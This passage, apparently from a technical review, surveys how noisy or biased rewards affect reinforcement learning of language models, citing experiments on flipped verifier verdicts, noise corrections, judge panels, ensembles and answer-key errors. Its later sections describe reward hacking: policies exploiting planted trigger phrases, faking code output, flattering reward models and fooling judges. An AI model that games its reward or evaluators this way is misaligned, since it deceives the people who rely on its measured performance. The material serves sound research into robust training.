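Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used GRPO for two passes through the data and varied $J$ by changing the reward's error rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as their equation predicts.

Gupta and Joshi report that at $J=0.3$ the policy scored 16.0% when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise. The learning equation predicts this order for a policy that is usually wrong. If 80% of responses are bad, learning runs at 51% of full speed when all the errors are false negatives and at 28% when they are all false positives. False negatives become the worse kind once most responses are good. Slower learning could by itself explain why both noisy runs were behind the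 clean one after two passes.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran their main experiment with three to six random seeds at each noise level. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 small Python problems from MBPP, with 48 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that the program passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse every test result for all 16 of its rollouts.

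The table shows scores on 90 other problems, averaged over two evaluations around step 250. The model scored 48.7 before training.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Change from clean training (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 89.0 | – |
| 10% | 6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 4 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
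| 50% | 4 | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Flipping 20% of the groups had little visible effect, though the intervals include a loss of almost three points. With 40% flipped, the policy still improved about 80% as much as it did in the clean run.

Some of that gain may not reflect better programming. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the −0.25 penalty, so every run had a reliable incentive to produce a code block. Early in training, many responses ran out of space before producing one. This probably explains why the runs with 50% flips peaked at 59.9 on average, above the starting score, before losing most of that increase.

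In a smaller test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% after training with 30% of groups flipped. But clean training had only raised the score from 54.0%, and each setting had only one run, so the test was unlikely to detect a moderate loss.

### Flipping a whole group or a single response

Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of flipping 10% of the test results. These are the final scores:

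| What they flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results in a group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All of one rollout's results | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Each result separately | 85.2 | 86.4 |

The last three rows come from only one or two runs per model, so the exact differences are uncertain. But in both models, flips that affected the whole group did less harm than separate flips.

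The reason is in the advantage formula. If no response gets the format penalty, flipping a whole group changes each reward from $r_i$ to $1-r_i$. The distance from the mean changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage is exactly reversed. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i']=(1-p)A_i+p(-A_i)=(1-2p)A_i$$

With 20% flips, the average update is 60% of its clean size and points in the same direction.

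Flipping rewards separately changes their averages in the same way as flipping whole groups, from $r_i$ to $p+(1-2p)r_i$. But GRPO then divides by a standard deviation that includes the errors. Suppose only one response in a group of 16 is correct and rewards are yes/no. Without errors, the correct response has an advantage of +3.87. If 10% of groups are flipped whole, its average advantage is +3.10. If each verdict has its own 10% chance of flipping, the average is +2.28, because one or two wrong responses are usually marked correct too, which reduces the correct response's advantage.

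The difference is greater when all 16 responses are correct. Flipping the whole group turns every pass into a failure, so the rewards are still equal and the advantages stay at zero. With separate flips, 81% of such groups contain at least one false failure, and a lone false failure gets an advantage of −3.87. Groups with all correct responses become more common as the policy improves.

When a flip affects a whole group, the entire update for that prompt points in the wrong direction. Sampling more rollouts for the prompt doesn't help because they all share the flip, so the errors cancel only over many prompts and steps.

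### Mathematics

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lv, Xie and colleagues (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on problems from a set of 57,000 mathematics questions. When the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Training collapsed when 50% were flipped. The results cover 150 steps of 128 questions each, about a third of the dataset, by which time the scores had levelled off.

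Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together because they expected separate flips only to slow training down. Plesner and colleagues found that separate flips did more harm than whole-question flips, but the two studies used different algorithms. Lv and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and that prediction is the baseline. Suppose every response to a question is correct and 40% of questions are flipped. The critic learns to predict 0.6, so all the responses get an advantage of +0.4 when the question isn't flipped and −0.6 when it is. GRPO would give them zero in both cases. Whole-question flips therefore add more noise under PPO than under GRPO.

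In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded responses only for containing phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check", with a penalty for repetition, and never checked the answers. The score on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%, which suggests that the policy needed little information about correctness. The score later fell because the policy kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brings out reasoning that the model learned in pretraining.

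They also trained policies on open-ended requests with reward models of different accuracy. When GPT-4o compared the results, the policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had a net lead of 4 points over the one trained with a 75% accurate model, and 25 points over the one trained with a 65% accurate model. A reward model repeats its errors when it scores the same text again, so this isn't a test of random noise. The less accurate reward models also gave less varied scores, which may have contributed to the gap.

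In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses. They flipped verdicts at random, deciding separately for each response, and trained five small models with Dr. GRPO for ten passes through the data, with five rollouts per question. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. The last column shows the effect of a correction explained two sections later.

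| Model and task | False positives, false negatives | Clean | Noisy | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| | 30%, 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
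| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10%, 20% | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| | 30%, 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The losses range from 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 30.7 for Llama-3.2-1B. Each number comes from a single run, and chance most likely explains why Llama-3.2-3B did better with heavy noise than with light noise.

### Why the losses differ so much

Youden's index ($J$) alone doesn't explain these results, because the run with the lowest $J$ in the table below lost far less than the run from El Mansouri and colleagues.

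| | Plesner and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | El Mansouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| $J$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Flipped together | Whole group | Whole question | Single response |
| KL penalty | No | No | Yes |
| Clipping | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss | 2.0 points | 3.8 points | 27.4 points |

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, noise lowers the accuracy that training finally reaches, however long it runs. The reward pushes the policy away from the reference copy and the penalty pulls it back. Noise weakens the push but leaves the pull unchanged. For Dr. GRPO, the balance point is

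$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}}{1-P_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{J}{\beta}$$

where $P$ is the policy's final chance of a correct answer, $P_{\text{ref}}$ the reference copy's chance, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference copy that is right 20% of the time, training ends at 65% with a perfect verifier and at 40% with $J=0.5$.

But El Mansouri and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$. At that strength, even $J=0.1$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, so the predicted final accuracy is above 99.9% with or without noise. The formula treats the policy as able to adjust to each prompt independently, which a real model can't do. Still, the KL penalty is unlikely to account for losses of 27 or 30 points.

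The lack of clipping is a more plausible explanation. Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a response's probability further once it has changed by a set amount, which limits the damage from a wrong reward. In a 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, El Mansouri and colleagues found that standard clipping raised the score from 51.3% to 57.0% with light noise, and from 41.8% to 48.5% with heavier noise. Very tight clipping lowered it. They didn't test clipping without noise, so it may simply help training in general.

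Separate flips probably contributed too, since they did more harm in Plesner and colleagues' comparison. But that comparison used GRPO, and Dr. GRPO avoids GRPO's division by a noisy standard deviation. The updates were also noisy even without the added errors, because each question had only five rollouts.

Lv and colleagues attribute the differences between models to reasoning ability. Llama-3.1-8B, which they consider weak at reasoning, collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, while Qwen-2.5-3B coped about as well as the 7B model. The other studies don't show a consistent advantage for Qwen. Qwen3-4B lost 27 points where Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, and Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 65.1 in Plesner and colleagues' single noisy run with 10% flips, close to the clean runs' 65.8.

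It is hard to tell slower learning from a lower final result. A curve that looks flat after 150 steps may still be rising slowly, and some of Plesner and colleagues' runs improved after step 259. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computing power can offset the noise by training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with different numbers of rollouts per prompt. The loss from noise persists even with many more rollouts. This is evidence that computing power cannot always make up for a poor verifier, but it is not strong evidence against "rate, not fate". More rollouts make each update less noisy without making the average update larger, so under the theory, training would also need more steps.

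### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the false positive rate $f_+$ and the false negative rate $f_-$, they can replace the measured reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}$$

The backward correction changes the rewards for a pass and a fail so that, on average, the corrected reward equals the true one. With a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. A good response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14\approx1$. A bad response passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is zero.

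*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this correction and a forward correction, which reweights each response's gradient and needs only the false negative rate, $f_-$. The forward correction can weight a pass by $f_-$ and a fail by $f_--1$, which are +0.2 and −0.8 with 20% false negatives. A good response then gets an average weight of $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and a bad one gets $-J$. Penalizing bad responses and giving good ones zero weight on average has the same average effect as rewarding the good ones.

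Cai and colleagues report that both corrections work better than uncorrected training, and that with the forward correction, models learn faster and training stays stable under heavier noise. Leaving the noise uncorrected can also damage other skills. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

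These corrections are limited because a yes/no reward has only two values. If the error rates are the same for every response, any correction just multiplies the rewards by one constant and adds another, so it cannot identify which verdicts were wrong. Neither step changes GRPO's advantages, so the backward correction alone has no effect there. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. The optimiser that El Mansouri and colleagues used largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, so the correction mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward term.

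To make the correction work in GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues subtract the variance that the errors add to each group's rewards. This gives an estimate of how much the true rewards vary, and they divide by that instead of the spread of the noisy rewards. This restores the extra weight that GRPO gives to prompts where nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

The corrections were tested with existing reward models, whose scores were turned into yes/no verdicts. Llama-3.2-1B, trained using Dr. GRPO and AceMath-7B-RM, had the largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2% on GSM8K. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of bad programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

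Run-to-run variation could account for some of these gains. Qwen3-0.6B scored 76.5% with plain GRPO and 72.8% with the backward correction alone. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, the two methods produce identical advantages, so the 3.7-point difference must be mostly chance, though they read it as evidence that the correction also needs the new variance estimate. The full correction scored 79.1%, so its gain over plain GRPO was smaller than that difference. Chance may also explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% after corrected training with light noise, five points higher than with clean rewards, although they suggest that the correction improves generalisation.

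Developers also have to know the error rates. To estimate them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data and introduced mistakes into half of the correct answers, which gave them about 750 good and 750 bad examples. By their bound, the resulting estimate of $J$ could still be off by about a fifth. A larger problem is that a verifier may not be as accurate on a policy's own mistakes as on artificial ones, and its error rates can change as the policy improves. Cai and colleagues partly address this by having a small language model recheck rejected answers during training to keep the estimate of the false negative rate up to date.

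### Random rewards that raise scores

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. With random rewards $J$ is zero, so the theory predicts no systematic change.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Plesner and colleagues show how clipping can have an effect even when the reward contains no information. If a response is equally likely to get an advantage of $+A$ or $-A$, the two updates cancel on average while its probability stays within the clipping limits. Beyond those limits, clipping removes only the update that would move the probability further away, so the remaining update moves it back. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training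 with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible outputs. A policy that concentrates on its most likely method will score higher if that method usually works.

A rival explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) tests for memorised questions by giving the model only the beginning of each one. The results point to memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo models. On LiveMathBench, which the study treats as uncontaminated, random rewards produced only a marginal gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's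 training data, but the model may still have seen the test questions.

The gain may also depend on what the starting model can already do. The chat format alone can hide much of a model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen base models score much lower with the official chat template, so some of the later improvement may just be the model getting used to the format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaces the training questions with random tokens, so the questions can't have taught the model anything. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens, random rewards raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The study found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen models.

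These explanations are compatible, and their shares may differ from model to model. In any case, a comparison with the untrained model can make a noisy verifier look much better than it is. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, random rewards alone produced 74% of the gain from correct ones. If a noisy verifier had produced 80%, its verdicts would have added very little. (A related dispute concerns training on wrong reference answers, which Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) argues is harmful, but those errors follow the model's own mistakes and aren't random.)

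Gains from training on a noisy reward should be compared with a run at $J=0$ that uses the same model and settings. At $J=0$, Lv and colleagues' policy collapsed and Plesner and colleagues' policy ended below its starting score on average, so the gains at 30% and 40% flips in those studies depended on the verdicts. Rad and colleagues also found no learning at $J=0$. El Mansouri and colleagues didn't test below $J=0.1$, so their results don't show how much of each model's score came from the reward.

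## Errors that averaging does not remove

The errors studied in the previous section were random, so a wrong verdict in one step did little to predict the verdicts in the next. But a trained reward model repeats its errors, even if the mistakes in its training labels were random.

The drug warnings from the section on averaging are an example. With only 20 relevant pairs, the labels had a 30% chance of favouring the responses without a warning. Suppose that happens, and the reward model learns to subtract half a point for a warning. The labelling errors were random, and a new set of labels would probably have favoured the responses with a warning. But the trained reward model subtracts half a point for every warning, so averaging over more of the policy's responses does not remove the error.

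Training also favours whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose that the true quality of 16 responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's errors have the same distribution and are unrelated to quality. The highest-scoring response will score about 2.5 points above average, with half of that due to quality and half to error. If the error were random each time, scoring the response again would give about 1.25 on average. But a reward model repeats the same error, so it gives the response 2.5 again, and the policy learns to write more responses like it.

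### What a fixed error does to the gradient

Let $b(x,y)$ be the reward model's fixed error on response $y$, and $B(\theta)$ the average of that error over the responses the policy writes. Timor and colleagues, whose result on zero-mean noise appeared earlier, also prove a result for biased rewards. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=g^*+\nabla_\theta B(\theta)$$

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g-g^*\rVert^2=\frac{V}{N}+\lVert\nabla_\theta B(\theta)\rVert^2$$

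where $g^*$ is the true gradient, $\hat g$ the estimate from $N$ rollouts, and $V$ the variance of an estimate from one rollout. The first term of the squared error shrinks as $N$ grows, and the second doesn't contain $N$ at all. Suppose $V$ is 100 times the second term. With 100 rollouts, the two terms are equal. With 10,000 rollouts, the bias makes up 99% of the squared error, and a developer who pays for more is getting a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

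Only the gradient of $B$ matters, so a large error can be harmless. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt equally, $B$ is constant, so its gradient is zero. An error on a response that the policy never writes also has no effect. Errors are harmful when they differ between responses the policy might write, because the policy can then raise its measured reward by writing the overrated ones more often.

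### Panels of judges

If one judge has a fixed error, a developer might average several judges and hope that their errors cancel. This depends on how similar the errors are. Let $k$ judges each have errors with variance $v$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\big[kv+k(k-1)rv\big]=\frac{v\,[1+(k-1)r]}{k}$$

With $n$ independent judges it would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

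$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $1/r$.

| Correlation between judges' errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If averaging nine judges reduces error variance only as much as averaging two independent judges would, then $1+8r=4.5$, and the correlation $r$ between the judges' errors is about 0.44. At that correlation, averaging nine judges removes half of a single judge's error variance, and averaging a million would remove only 56%, because the remaining 44% comes from error that the judges share.

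*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports numbers close to these for a panel of nine language models from seven families, all released in 2024 or 2025. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.440, so the panel was worth 1.99 independent votes. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.391 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of those questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

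Hard questions could make even independent judges fail together. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty of that kind explains little of the correlation. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

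Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent voters. On RewardBench, the best single judge scored 95.5% and the panel 92.7%, though a developer needs correct answers to know which judge is best. Kohli measured the panel's accuracy on fixed questions and didn't train a policy on its votes. A policy trained on them would probably make the shared errors more common, because those errors still earn a reward after averaging.

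### Reward-model ensembles

Averaging reward models should work better when their errors come from chance events in training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this by pretraining five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

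The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. For the largest size, accuracy on a dialogue task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Their rankings diverged further once a policy had trained on one of them, especially with a weak KL penalty. Each reward model had its own fixed errors that didn't show up in held-out accuracy.

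Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models gave better policies than single models, and that ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs. Each model's scores could have a different zero for each prompt, so they made scores comparable across models by adding a penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. But some faults survived in every ensemble because all the members had learned the same preferences from the same data. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for quality, and the dialogue policies overused stock answer formats.

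In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reward models' errors average to zero for each response, a policy trained on a large enough ensemble performs as well as one trained on the true reward. They also prove that adding more models to the ensemble doesn't remove an error the models share.

Agreement within an ensemble can also help find bad labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same human preferences in different random orders. In about 25% of the training pairs, the response that the labeler had rejected got the higher average score from the ten models. In one of these pairs, the labeler had chosen "That's a tough one" over a page of sensible advice on how to study for a test.

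The researchers then sorted a validation set by how strongly the ten models supported each label, and had GPT-4 judge the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 best-supported pairs and 16.4% of the 500 worst-supported ones. So reward models don't memorise every labeling error, and many similar pairs with correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. The same averaging would also override the label of a careful labeler who noticed something that most others missed.

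### Human judgements that lean one way

A reward model learns a bias that most labelers share as if it were a real preference. Suppose two answers are equally good and labelers choose the longer one 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then about 0.4 when it should be zero, and more labels make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The policy can gain 0.4 points by padding its answers, so padding still raises its reward if it lowers their quality by 0.3 points.

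Tripathi and colleagues' tests with rewritten answers showed that language-model judges reward length and flattery. The wordy summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study suggest a similar length bias in reward models trained on human preferences, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests that users' thumbs-up ratings favour agreement. None of this evidence reliably measures how large either bias is in human labels.

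Even when people rate inconsistently, their errors can lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who contradicted themselves in two datasets of human ratings. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

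In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half, so their inconsistency is not symmetric noise that would cancel in the average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the 13 points as the effect of this removal, but it is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

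The 18.6% figure also needs careful interpretation, because removing any large group of annotators would flip some close majorities. A consistent annotator can still be wrong about what counts as harmful.

The limits of the scale may also explain the direction of the error. Someone who answers carelessly about a request that deserves a 95 can rate it at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. Random answers therefore pull extreme averages towards the middle, and harmful requests would look milder than they are. Collecting more ratings from the same people wouldn't correct this. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering the annotators improves a reward model.

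### Random and exploitable errors on the same task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer. They introduced errors into the verifier, some random and others dependent on a feature of the response, such as its layout or a particular word. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and 4 rollouts per problem.

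The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 other problems, graded without the planted errors.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
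| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite opening | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points but OLMo's by up to 13.5, so they were not harmless within 500 steps. The exploitable errors did far more damage, and the worst almost eliminated the ability to do the task. The pattern was the same with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

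The two planted words had such different effects because the policy learned to write different things along with them. When the word was a polite opening, the policy added it and then did ordinary arithmetic. Soon nearly every response had the word and got a reward of 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. When the word was a programming language, the policy wrote imitation code and made up the output, so it learned a bad method in place of the good one.

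A simple calculation shows when a trick of this kind pays. Let $c$ be the policy's accuracy without the word, $c_w$ its accuracy with the word, and $h$ the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer containing the word. The average rewards are

$$\text{with the word: } c_w+(1-c_w)h \qquad\qquad \text{without it: } c$$

If the word doesn't affect accuracy, using it always increases the reward. If it ruins the answer, so that $c_w$ is about zero, using it increases the reward only while $h$ is greater than $c$. When $h=1$, honest work can never earn a higher reward than using the word. When $h=0.5$, honest work earns more once the policy gets more than half the problems right.

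Egashira and colleagues tried smaller values of $h$ with the harmful word, and the results fit this reasoning. With $h$ at 80%, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

The effect of a reward error also depends on how often the policy uses the rewarded trick before training. In 51 further runs, each planted error rewarded a different three-word phrase. Two of the phrases were about equally associated with wrong answers, but one appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses and the other in 5.9%. Rewarding the more common phrase led to an accuracy of 2%, because the model ended up repeating its instructions. Accuracy reached 89% with the less common one, because the model stopped using the phrase while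 it was learning to answer correctly.

The error rate at the start of training does not predict these effects well. A verifier that wrongly accepts a rare word initially has a false positive rate close to zero and a Youden's index close to 1. Egashira and colleagues also changed the verifier that accepts nearly correct answers so that it wrongly accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This removed about half of the errors, but the trained policy was worse, particularly with OLMo. One-sided errors seem to teach a policy to err in that direction.

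Systematic rejections did less harm because the policy could avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. The policy can do this only if the verifier accepts correct answers in some other form. If a verifier rejects every correct answer in some field, the policy can't learn that field from it.

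Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep training from plateauing, though progress was still delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the rewarded trick but combined it with correct work.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A verifier that works perfectly can still give wrong rewards if its reference answer is wrong. It then grades every rollout for that question against the same wrong answer, each time the question is used.

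Shao and colleagues, who ran the random-reward experiment described earlier, also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the reference answers and found that it still improved considerably. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked that training set in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

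Training on wrong reference answers gave scores 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems, than training on correct ones. The scores were no higher than after training with a reward only for putting the answer in the required format. As the share of wrong reference answers rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

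The policy received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. It already tended to make these mistakes, so it found the rewarded answers easily, and training made it more confident in them. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the bad data was better.

Random reference answers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. The advantage formula suggests why. A correct answer almost never matches a random number, so nearly all groups get no reward. When a single rollout matches by chance, it gets a large advantage.

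Errors of this kind also occur in ordinary datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used set of questions that a model has to translate into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected data. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original data. The forward correction for random verifier errors didn't reliably help.

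These losses are serious, but much smaller than the collapse Egashira and colleagues reported. A wrong answer rewarded on one question earns nothing on the next, so the policy has no single trick to learn. On the mathematics problems, the damage grew gradually with the number of wrong references.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy trains hard on an imperfect reward and the measured reward keeps rising, while the true reward first rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller models to imitate it. When a policy was trained for long enough on one of the smaller models, its score from the large model fell.

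A small example reproduces the curve. Suppose the reference copy of a model writes plain responses 79% of the time, good ones 20% of the time and flattering ones 1% of the time. A good response has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The reward model scores the plain and good ones correctly but gives the flattering ones a 2. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises the objective is

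$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the measured reward. A weaker penalty allows more optimisation:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Flattering responses | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 1% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.33 | 46% | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 1.70 | 0.26 |
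| 0.2 | 88% | 1.88 | 0.12 |

At first, training mostly replaces plain responses with good ones, so both rewards rise. Once few plain responses are left, flattering responses start to replace the good ones. This change is not visible in the measured reward. The reward model is the same in every row, and it was right about 99% of the responses that the policy wrote before training.

A weak penalty is dangerous because the formula is exponential. Overrating a response by $\delta$ multiplies its weight by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so an error of 2 points multiplies it by about 7 when $\beta=1$ and by nearly 3,000 when $\beta=0.25$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a general version, in which the gap between training on the true reward and training on the proxy grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\beta$. (In the table the damage levels off, because the true reward can't fall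 below zero.) Their theory describes a policy that makes the best possible use of its KL budget, but PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of that in their tests.

Newer training runs show the same divergence. Gupta and Joshi report several cases:

- A policy trained against a yes/no judge found outputs that the judge wrongly accepted, and training collapsed in five of ten runs.
- A small model rewarded only by a reward model that grades reasoning steps fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K.
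- A policy rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own group fell from 44.0% to 2.4% accuracy while its training reward went up.

The last case can occur without a faulty judge. If the policy always gives the same answer, every rollout agrees with the majority, whether or not the answer is correct.

The measurement of true reward can also be wrong. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained with judges that reason before answering learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true reward. A plot of proxy against true reward would not reveal this problem, because both curves contain the same error.

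### Errors the policy does not exploit

Some systematic errors cause neither a plateau nor a collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the leaky MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The share of reward that came from faulty programs didn't grow over 800 steps. The tests miss different bugs in different problems, so a bug that passes the tests for one problem is of little use on others.

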